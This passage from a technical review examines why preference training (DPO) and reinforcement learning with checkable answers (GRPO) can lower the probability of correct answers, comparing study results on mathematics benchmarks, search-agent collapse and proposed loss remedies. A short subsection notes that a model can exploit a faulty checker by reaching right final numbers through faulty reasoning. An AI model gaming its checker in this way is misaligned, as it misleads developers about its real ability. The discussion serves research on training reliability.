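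The log-probability columns show the change during training. For the 13B model, only the fully on-policy pairs improved accuracy, and they were also the only pairs whose chosen solutions became less likely. Every other set made the chosen solutions more likely and the model worse at mathematics. One would expect the opposite if displacement were the main cause of lost accuracy.

Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy pairs to a slower fall in the likelihood of the rejected solutions. This explanation fits the best result but not the order of the others, because the fully off-policy pairs had the second-slowest fall and the lowest accuracy.

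The 33B model improved with all four sets, and the differences between the sets were small. If one counts every correct final answer, regardless of the quality of its reasoning, the fully off-policy pairs did best, with 38.1% against 37.5% for the on-policy pairs. On-policy data therefore clearly helped the weaker model, but it helped the stronger one little, if at all, on this test. The learning rate is uncertain because the paper gives both 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶.

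### Changing only the digits

If pairs with a small edit distance were generally harmful, DPO should do badly when the two answers differ only in their numbers. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained models on such pairs. They split GSM8K's human-written solutions into single steps, used each correct step as a chosen answer, and replaced its digits at random to make the rejected answer. The prompt contained the problem and the earlier steps.

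They first put Falcon2-11B, an openly available model, through SFT on the correct steps. Preference training then gave these GSM8K scores:

| Method | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 54.7% |
| SFT | 55.4% |
| DPO | 58.9% |
| IPO | 56.4% |
| ORPO | 55.4% |
| KTO | 54.6% |

DPO did best, even though Lahlou and colleagues tuned the settings for each method separately. Using three corrupted versions of each step raised its score slightly further, to 59.3%. Training on near-identical pairs made the model better at mathematics, whether or not the correct steps lost probability. The result doesn't refute the theory of shared endings, because a single step contains little text after a wrong digit.

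More natural mistakes were less useful. Falcon scored 53.7% after DPO when a smaller model, Gemma-2B, wrote the rejected steps, and 51.4% with three such steps per correct one. A weak model sometimes writes a valid step, which DPO then teaches the stronger model to avoid. The researchers tried to prevent this by corrupting the digits in the weak model's steps as well.

Near-identical pairs also worked on a different kind of reasoning. In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) trained models on puzzles that require inferring a rule and applying it to a grid of coloured cells. They made rejected answers by slightly altering the correct grid, for example by shifting it or recolouring a few cells. DPO after SFT raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points across three models and six sets of puzzles, counting only the best type of alteration for each model and set. Using any single type throughout gave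 an average gain of 1.7 to 2.0 points.

### Later successes, and a warning

In work on newer models, DPO usually improves mathematical performance or leaves it unchanged. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write five solutions to each problem. They kept only problems with two or three correct solutions, then paired the correct and incorrect solutions that a reward model scored highest. This left about 1,100 to 1,600 pairs, a tiny fraction of the number Pang and colleagues used.

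With ordinary sampling, DPO raised the GSM8K score from 76.1% to 77.6%. A more elaborate method prompted the model for five different approaches to each problem, then for a solution using each one. DPO on those solutions reached 81.2%, and SimPO reached 83.2%. On 500 MATH problems, DPO raised accuracy from 48.2% to 52.4%.

These figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because each comes from the best of five checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself. The averages show how unstable training could be. When the solutions came from a prompt that asked for reasoning and reflection, SimPO's best GSM8K score was 77.6%, but its average over the five checkpoints was 53.0%, so the other four averaged only about 47%. With solutions from a tree search, SimPO's average on MATH was 24.2%, half the starting score. A developer who saved only the final model could therefore have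 reported a collapse even though the best checkpoint had improved on the starting score.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chosen solution has to be correct. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions from a smaller model in the same family, using all four combinations of correct and incorrect. The average score on mathematical tests rose from 71.1% to 73.0% when the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect. The other three combinations also helped, including pairs in which the chosen solution was incorrect and the rejected one correct.

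If training a model to prefer wrong answers also improves it, then a small gain of one or two points doesn't show that DPO taught the model to tell good reasoning from bad. The preference pairs might instead have changed how the model lays out its solutions.

In the same study, Lee and colleagues used solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model as the chosen answers and solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B, whereas SFT on the chosen solutions made it worse. Researchers call this use of the gap between two weak answers delta learning. Adding an NLL term would work against it, because the term trains the model to imitate the chosen solutions, which are worse than its own.

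Developers have used delta learning in full-scale models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reasoning model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It reports consistent gains at all three stages, and reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

One of the Olmo 3 preference datasets pairs reasoning by the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with reasoning by the 0.6-billion-parameter version. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on this dataset initially made another model less accurate than it had been after SFT. That model was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and it had extra mechanisms to spread the work evenly among them. The same recipe did not reduce the accuracy of an ordinary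 dense model. When the developers switched off the balancing mechanisms during DPO, the mixture-of-experts model kept its reasoning ability. The preference loss therefore did not cause the drop in accuracy, or at least was not the only cause.

A large gap in strength between the two models that supply the training answers does not guarantee better mathematical performance. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models as sources of training answers for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. On average, its GSM8K score fell by 0.03 points and its score on 500 MATH problems rose by 0.48 points. Training on an existing mixture of preference data raised its GSM8K score by 3.6 points.

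### Which conditions separate gains from collapses?

The table compares six DPO runs without an NLL term. Changes are measured from the model's score just before DPO. Dokmeci and colleagues' figure is for their best checkpoint, and the settings listed for Xu and colleagues are those of their own method.

| Source | Starting model | Pairs | Learning rate | β | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
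| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat | Own solutions | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | +6.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | The same, after SFT | The same solutions | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | −4.9 |
| Dokmeci and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own solutions, varied approaches | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | +5.1 |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Falcon2-11B, after SFT | Single steps, altered digits | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | +3.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | Whole solutions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | +0.9 |
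| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2-7B-SFT | Whole solutions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | −61.0 |

Neither learning rate nor $\beta$ distinguishes the studies that found gains from those that found losses. Dokmeci and colleagues used the same learning rate as Xu and colleagues with a smaller $\beta$, which restrains the model less, and still saw a gain. Lahlou and colleagues also saw a gain with the highest learning rate in the table, though they trained only small added matrices, a technique that tolerates higher rates. Learning rate can still matter a great deal for a given model and dataset, as it did when SimPO training on chat data damaged Llama-3-Instruct's mathematical performance.

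Prior SFT on mathematical solutions is a better warning sign. Every model that clearly got worse on GSM8K after plain DPO had been through it. Such a model already gives correct solutions a high probability, so DPO has less room to improve it and can undo more of what it learned. But prior SFT is not sufficient to cause a loss, since Falcon2-11B and DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT had also been through it and did not decline.

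Comparing single steps looks safer than comparing whole solutions. In the experiments with Step-DPO and *PORT*, the largest loss on GSM8K was 4 points, in the run with three Gemma-written steps for every correct one. On-policy pairs also look safer, although the evidence comes mainly from one 13-billion-parameter model.

When training stops may matter as much as any of these. Pang and colleagues chose how long to train by testing checkpoints on 1,000 held-out problems, and Dokmeci and colleagues reported their best epoch. Xu and colleagues describe a full pass over the data and don't mention selecting a checkpoint. If Qwen2-7B-SFT improved at first and collapsed later, an earlier checkpoint would have given an ordinary result instead of the worst one in the table.

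## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers have the same problem?

DPO on mathematical solutions looked safer when the model being trained had written them. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also trains on the model's own solutions, but the model keeps writing new ones throughout training, and a program checks each final answer. Correct solutions can still gain very little probability or even lose some. Accuracy in mathematics usually rises anyway, sometimes partly because training makes wrong solutions less likely. The worst failures occur in models that use tools such as search engines, whose training can collapse completely.

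### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice:

1. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
2. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.
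3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This gives +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.
4. The update raises the log-probability of every token in the correct answers, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers that of every token in the wrong answers, with a weight of 0.58.

The total upward weight, 2 × 1.73, equals the total downward weight, 6 × 0.58. The weights for single answers depend on how many of the eight are correct:

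| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training therefore strongly raises the probability of a rare correct answer and strongly lowers that of a rare wrong one. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

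GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Let $\gamma$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let $A$ be the answer's advantage. Training maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\gamma A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\gamma,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\gamma$ within the given range. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token in a correct answer gets no further push once it is 20% more probable, and a token in a wrong answer gets none once it is 20% less probable.

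When GRPO samples two answers, one right and one wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. The first update pushes the right answer's probability up and the wrong answer's down equally hard, as DPO does with a preference pair. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed that, for larger groups, GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards amounts to preference training between a group of correct answers and a group of incorrect ones.

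GRPO shares one of DPO's weaknesses. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) points out that GRPO scores an answer by its clipped probability ratios rather than its probability, so improving the objective doesn't necessarily make correct answers more probable than wrong ones.

### What fresh answers fix

In the earlier example of squeezing, the rejected token had a probability of 0.01, and pushing it down mostly moved probability between the other tokens. A fixed dataset applies that push every time the pair appears in training. A model trained with GRPO would write the token only about once in 100 tries, so the average push is about 100 times weaker, and it gets weaker still as the token becomes rarer.

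Training on fresh answers also helps with a problem DPO has, which is its lack of control over answers outside the dataset. If training moves probability to a new mistake, the model starts making that mistake, the checker marks it wrong, and later updates push its probability down.

The same parameters produce both right and wrong answers, and GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, including those in its correct steps. Gradient entanglement can therefore occur even when the model has just written the answers.

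A correct answer can also lose probability to another correct answer. In a toy experiment, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a model on a task with three correct tokens. GRPO concentrated probability on one of them even when all three started equally likely, because a token that happens to come up more often gets more reinforcement. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high.

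### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues found that GRPO often raises the probability of correct answers only slightly and sometimes lowers it. They call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, which occurs for a correct answer $y^+$ if

$$\log \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \log \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon \geq 0$. With $\epsilon$ at zero, this is ordinary displacement. With a positive $\epsilon$, a correct answer that becomes slightly more probable counts too, so "displacement" can be a misleading name for what is only slow progress.

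The researchers tested two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME competition problems. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and they kept only the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, made one GRPO update and measured how the average log-probability of the correct answers changed.

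In the DeepSeek model, correct answers became less probable for a significant share of the questions. In the Qwen models, the probability of many correct answers barely changed. When the researchers repeated the update without the negative gradient, correct answers gained several times as much probability on many of the questions where they had gained least. On some questions, though, the larger Qwen model's correct answers gained less without the negative gradient, so penalising wrong answers can also make correct ones more probable.

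The first-order approximation used for DPO explains why gains can be small. In the group with two correct answers, suppose a correct answer's gradient has a squared norm of 4 and an inner product of 3 with every other answer's gradient. Its log-probability then changes in proportion to 1.73 × (4 + 3) − 0.577 × (6 × 3), or about 1.7. Without the wrong answers' contribution, the change would be 12.1. If the wrong answers resemble the correct one more closely, with inner products of 4, the correct answer's log-probability falls, with a change of −1.7.

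Deng and colleagues report that the questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly correct. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong solution listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the final set, so it gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises that whole solution, even though most of it is correct.

A score based on the similarity of hidden embeddings, which extends the theory behind CHES, provides better evidence than such examples. The ten questions with the highest scores included five of the ten with the smallest gains for the DeepSeek model and six of the ten for the Qwen maths model, compared with about two expected from random selection.

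These single updates show how training on a question affects the answers to that question. They leave out the effects of other questions in the same batch, which can reverse the direction of the change, as Kim and colleagues found with DPO.

### Does removing the negative gradient help?

Removing the negative gradient did not improve mathematical accuracy in an experiment by Deng and colleagues, though it should have if lazy displacement were the main obstacle. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way on MATH averaged 39.8% on five mathematical tests, against 41.1% with ordinary GRPO. The difference is small, and half of it comes from one AIME problem, but the result provides no evidence that larger gains in the probability of correct answers lead to higher accuracy. Both versions did far better than the untrained model, which scored 19.1%, so displacement at most slowed the improvement.

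A more selective remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty only on the tokens that do most harm. Each token in a wrong answer gets the score

$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\,\langle h_{i,k},\, h\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the token, and $h_{i,k}$ is the corresponding embedding for token $k$ of correct answer $i$. The factor $\alpha_{i,k}$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means that penalising the token would take more probability from the correct answers. If the score passes a threshold, which depends on how strongly the correct answers support one another, the method multiplies the token's penalty by a factor below 1.

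In the problem about primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the wrong solution. In the single-update tests, removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens raised the correct answers' gains for every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less, so the score does identify tokens whose penalties limit the correct answers' gains.

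Its effect on accuracy is less certain. The table gives average scores on the five tests:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

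NTHR raised the average every time, but the largest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, came from solving six more problems on the two smallest tests, AIME and AMC. On the other three tests combined, that model did slightly worse than with plain GRPO. Each average gives a 30-problem test the same weight as a 500-problem test, so a few lucky answers can raise it by one or two points.

Nearly correct answers may also be especially useful for training, because they isolate the mistake. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions. This is compatible with the case for NTHR, which is meant to penalise the mistake but not the steps around it.

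### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tried the reverse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems by penalising solutions that the checker marked wrong, without reinforcing correct ones. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
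|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalising wrong answers alone gave almost the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO, and the model still solved more problems when given more attempts. Rewarding correct answers alone made the model's answers less varied, so extra attempts helped less. On MATH, penalising wrong answers alone raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while rewarding correct answers alone did not improve it.

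Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the mechanism behind squeezing, which shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely. For a model that is already good at mathematics, those tokens are often correct. The share of correct answers among samples rose during training, even though no update directly reinforced them. The negative gradient can therefore make correct answers more likely as a group, even if it leaves particular ones less likely than they would otherwise be.

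This depends on the model's prior knowledge, and most of the experiments used Qwen models with strong mathematical skills. Accuracy also declined noticeably when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps. The version that kept correct answers at a tenth of their weight didn't show this decline.

A small rise in the probability of correct answers can be useful when a model gets many attempts. *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the team behind NTHR, treats a smaller rise as a way to preserve probability for other solutions. Strengthening the updates on tokens that favour the observed correct answers improved single-attempt accuracy, whereas strengthening the updates on tokens that hold those answers back improved Pass@k.

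Wang and colleagues reached a similar view by tracking GRPO on function-calling tasks. The gradient from good answers moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training, while the negative gradient mostly offset that movement. They suggest that the negative gradient keeps the model exploring, although moving away from the final answers doesn't prove that the model is finding better ones. Varying the strength of the negative gradient during training gave higher scores than plain GRPO, including on 500 MATH problems.

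The amount of training on wrong solutions also matters. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) added wrong solutions from a stronger teacher model to two correct ones for each problem. Adding one wrong solution raised average accuracy over 32 attempts by 1.4 points, but adding a second lowered it by 0.45 points. These solutions came from another model, so the experiment is closer to DPO with off-policy pairs than to ordinary GRPO.

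### Collapse in models that search

The strongest evidence that displacement harms reinforcement learning comes from models that answer factual questions with a search engine. These models write a query, read the results and either search again or answer. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters this way. Under plain GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their rewards dropped to zero.

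The collapse developed in stages. At first, rewards rose while the probability of correct answers hardly changed. In one run, that probability then fell steadily from about step 60 to step 120, while rewards kept rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and rewards began to fall.

The model's predictions also became much less certain before the collapse, and it began to write nonsense. The length of its answers and its use of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so neither explains the change.

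Searching makes entanglement worse because many failed attempts begin with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts found the same documents as the first search in a correct attempt. GRPO penalised those good searches because the final answer was wrong, so the probability of the first search fell faster than that of the next action.

The search engine returns text unlike the model's own writing, which adds to the problem because the model then gives lower probabilities to whatever it writes next. Unlikely tokens have larger gradients, so the updates against wrong attempts grow stronger as the model becomes less confident, which reduces its confidence further. Deng and colleagues call this loop a "death spiral".

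The proposed remedy, LLDS, resembles DPOP. For every attempt that scores at least its group's average, LLDS compares the current probability of each action, such as a search or an answer, with its probability before the update. If the action as a whole has become less probable, LLDS adds a penalty for the tokens whose probability fell. Without the penalty, one model collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

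The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions. The researchers took the GRPO scores from an earlier project's best checkpoints before collapse, to avoid comparing LLDS with a collapsed model.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

Reducing the penalty's weight on the final answer, to encourage more searching, raised the first model's score from 36.0% to 44.0%. This gain was larger than the one from LLDS itself, so preserving probability accounted for only part of the model's improvement.

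This is much better causal evidence than the DPO studies, because the fall in probability came well before the collapse and a penalty aimed at the fall prevented the collapse. But the penalty also keeps the model closer to its previous version, which could stabilise training even if the fall in probability isn't what causes the collapse. The model also got higher rewards for about 60 steps while its correct answers were losing probability, so the fall did not immediately harm performance.

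### Other explanations for the collapse

Papers from 2026 confirm that training with tools is unstable but give different explanations for it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied models that solve mathematical problems by writing and running code. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a version trained without tools. The model used code about as often as before, but less of the code ran successfully.

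The paper attributes this to the penalties on the code itself. Suppose a correct attempt takes two turns and contains 40 tokens of code, while a wrong one takes four turns and contains 120. The paper's version of GRPO averages rewards over turns, which gives the correct attempt an advantage of 1.41 and the wrong one −0.71. The net push on the code tokens is 40 × 1.41 − 120 × 0.71, or about −29, so the model becomes less likely to write code, even if much of the code in the wrong attempt was fine. Models also tend to try again after an error, which makes failed attempts longer and adds to the imbalance.

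In this account, code tokens lose probability directly, so correct solutions need not lose it through shared parameters. Some experimental support comes from the proposed remedy, TACA, which raises the advantages of code tokens whenever their average is negative, compares attempts with and without tools, and trains the model to imitate code from earlier correct attempts. Average accuracy on six mathematical tests rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 42.6% to 46.0% for one with 7 billion. The smaller model scored 30.3% without the adjustment for negative averages and 30.2% without the imitation, so the adjustment accounts for only part of the gain.

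Lazy displacement is a plausible cause of one kind of collapse, but probably not of all of them. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes collapse to updates that over-amplify the control tokens that structure tool use, and finds that alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training is more stable. In *TAPO* (2026), which trains search models that also handle images, plain GRPO made predictions steadily more certain and searches less frequent, whereas in the text-only search models, predictions became less certain before the collapse and the frequency of valid searches hardly changed.

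### A faulty checker is a different problem

Reinforcement learning can also go wrong because the checker rewards bad answers. For example, if the checker looks only at the final number, training can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result, which is a form of reward over-optimisation. Likelihood displacement can happen even with a perfect checker, because it comes from how the updates interact inside the network.

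A checker can also reject good answers. In one example from the lazy displacement study, a solution reached the right result but didn't present it in the required format, so it received no reward. GRPO then penalised correct mathematics, and the correct answers in the same group gained little probability. The checking error contributed to displacement, although the model hadn't exploited the checker.

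A developer can't distinguish these problems from the reward curve alone, since rewards can rise both when a model exploits its checker and when its correct answers are losing probability. The developer would need to check a sample of the rewarded solutions by hand and separately track the probability of the correct ones.

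## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A remedy for likelihood displacement can keep chosen answers probable, improve chat or preserve mathematical accuracy. Most papers test only the first two, and neither guarantees that mathematical accuracy is preserved. For example, Yuan's model became 30 points worse at sorting questions even though its chosen answers stayed about as likely as before.

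DPOP's penalty and an added SFT or NLL term directly raise the probability of chosen answers. Other remedies push down the probability of rejected answers less strongly, change the divergence used to derive the loss, or treat difficult preference pairs differently.

### Weakening the push against rejected answers

DPO gives its two pushes equal weight. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplied the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number $f$ just below 1:

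$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - f\,\hat r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount raises the loss here, whereas under DPO it leaves the loss unchanged. The three outcomes in the earlier example all had a DPO loss of 0.22. With $f$ at 0.75, the loss is 0.33 if both log-probabilities fall, 0.27 if the chosen answer's rises and the rejected answer's falls, and 0.21 if both rise.

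The entanglement example, with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, shows the price. The table gives the changes in log-probability from one small step at the start of training, up to a common factor:

| $f$ | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.00 | −4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | 2.80 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.50 | +0.50 | 1.00 |

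A smaller $f$ weakens the push against the rejected answer, which usually helps the chosen answer but slows the growth of the margin. Yang and colleagues proved that, compared with a DPO step, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, while the extra change in the margin depends on $(1-f)(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2)$. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ was positive for 71% of pairs, and $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2$ was negative for 82%. In the 29% of pairs where $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ was not positive, a smaller $f$ doesn't help the chosen answer.

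Setting $f$ above 1 is dangerous because the loss then keeps decreasing as the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fall together, however far they fall. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with $f$ at 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

With $f$ at 0.95, chosen answers stayed far more likely than after DPO. Perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability per token rises, was 4.5 on held-out chosen answers, against 19.0 for DPO. But chat performance did not visibly improve. On MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4o scored out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with this setting and 6.51 with DPO.

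On Llama, the best fixed value of $f$, 0.9, scored 6.74, but no fixed value beat DPO on Qwen 2-7B. The researchers tried 16 settings per model, including some that varied $f$ during training, so the best scores partly reflect luck. DPO-Shift beat DPO in a head-to-head comparison when $f$ was close to 1. But the researchers showed the judge the dataset's reference answer and told it to reward closeness to that answer, which favours any method that keeps the answer likely. They compared DPO-Shift only with DPO and did not test mathematics.

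Chen and colleagues' reward calibration adjusts the balance between the upward and downward pushes during training instead of fixing it in advance. The target is the middle of the disentanglement band, the range of upward-to-downward ratios in which the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls. In the example, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8 and the target is 1.5. Starting from DPO's ratio of 1, calibration multiplies the upward push by √1.5 (about 1.22) and divides the downward push by the same number. The chosen answer then rises by 0.82 and the rejected one falls by 1.22. As with DPO-Shift, the gap between them grows more slowly, by 2.04 instead of 3.

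Computing full gradient norms at every step would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from the output side of the network and average over recent steps. This lengthened training from about 11 to 11.4 hours for Mistral 7B, where they trained only small added matrices, and from 50 to 59 minutes for a small model, where they trained every parameter.

The clearest chat result comes from Pythia-2.8B, where DPO with calibration had a 70.6% win rate against the baseline on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was only 51.4% for a loss that already treated the two answers separately.

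Calibration barely changed mathematical accuracy after DPO on Mistral 7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised GSM8K scores for five of seven losses, but by at most 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 on each score. The one large gain was on Mistral 7B with DDRO, a loss based on estimating probability ratios. The model scored 0% on GSM8K after DDRO alone and 38.1% with calibration. So calibration can help when training would otherwise fail, at least in this one case, but there's little sign that it improves accuracy when training already works.

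Chen and colleagues also report that calibration raised DPO's average benchmark score on Mistral 7B by 12 points, but this gain may come from a fault in the evaluation. Without calibration, the DPO model had exactly the same scores as the failed DDRO model on three benchmarks. One was ARC, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, on which it scored 22.7%, about what guessing would give. Yet it scored a normal 37.6% on GSM8K, and a model that can solve those word problems should do better than chance on school science.

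A more drastic option is to stop pushing down the rejected answer's probability. DPO-PG, from *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), raises the chosen answer's probability but removes the part of the update that would also raise the rejected one's. In the example, the chosen answer gains 1.22 and the rejected one does not change. The paper reports that DPOP and Cal-DPO, another loss designed to keep chosen answers likely, became unstable when trained for several epochs on about 100,000 pairs, while DPO-PG reliably raised the chosen answers' log-probability. These results do not show whether DPO-PG improves chat or mathematics.

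### Keeping the pair's total probability constant

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, left the two pushes alone and added a penalty on changes in the pair's combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

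$\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If it starts at 0.5 for both the chosen and rejected answers, and the rejected answer's value falls to 0.3, the penalty is zero only if the chosen answer's value rises to 0.7. If the two values instead fall to 0.45 and 0.35, their sum drops from 1 to 0.8 and the penalty is about 0.05λ.

With this penalty, DPO kept the chosen answers about as likely throughout training on UltraFeedback. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers report relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9% on general benchmarks. A 20% relative gain would raise a win rate from 30% to 36%, for example.

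They also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. After DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a typical answer had lost about 10. That drop alone makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while the recorded answers become extremely improbable. In a mathematical solution, the harm would depend on whether that token was a number or a word such as "therefore".

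### Changing the divergence behind the loss

The KL divergence in DPO's derivation belongs to a larger family, the $f$-divergences, which have the form

$$D_\phi(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\phi$ sets the penalty for each probability ratio $t$. For KL divergence, $\phi(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at 1. This is harmless when the sum covers every possible answer, because the probabilities must sum to one and the ratios can't all be below 1. But the DPO loss is also consistent with an objective that applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset, which explains the earlier bound of $1/e$ on their probability ratios.

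*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* proves that, under the same assumption about rewards, if $\phi$ has its minimum at some $c$ no greater than 1, the bound is $c$. Displacement is certain at the optimum if $c$ is below 1, so avoiding it requires $\phi$ to have its minimum at 1 or above.

The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses $\phi(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. With $t_w$ and $t_l$ as the probability ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

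$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right)\right]$$

The condition removes one reason why displacement must occur, but it is not known to be sufficient to prevent it. The SquaredPO loss can still decrease when both answers become less likely. For example, with $\beta$ at 0.01, if the chosen answer loses 0.5 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 4, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.11.

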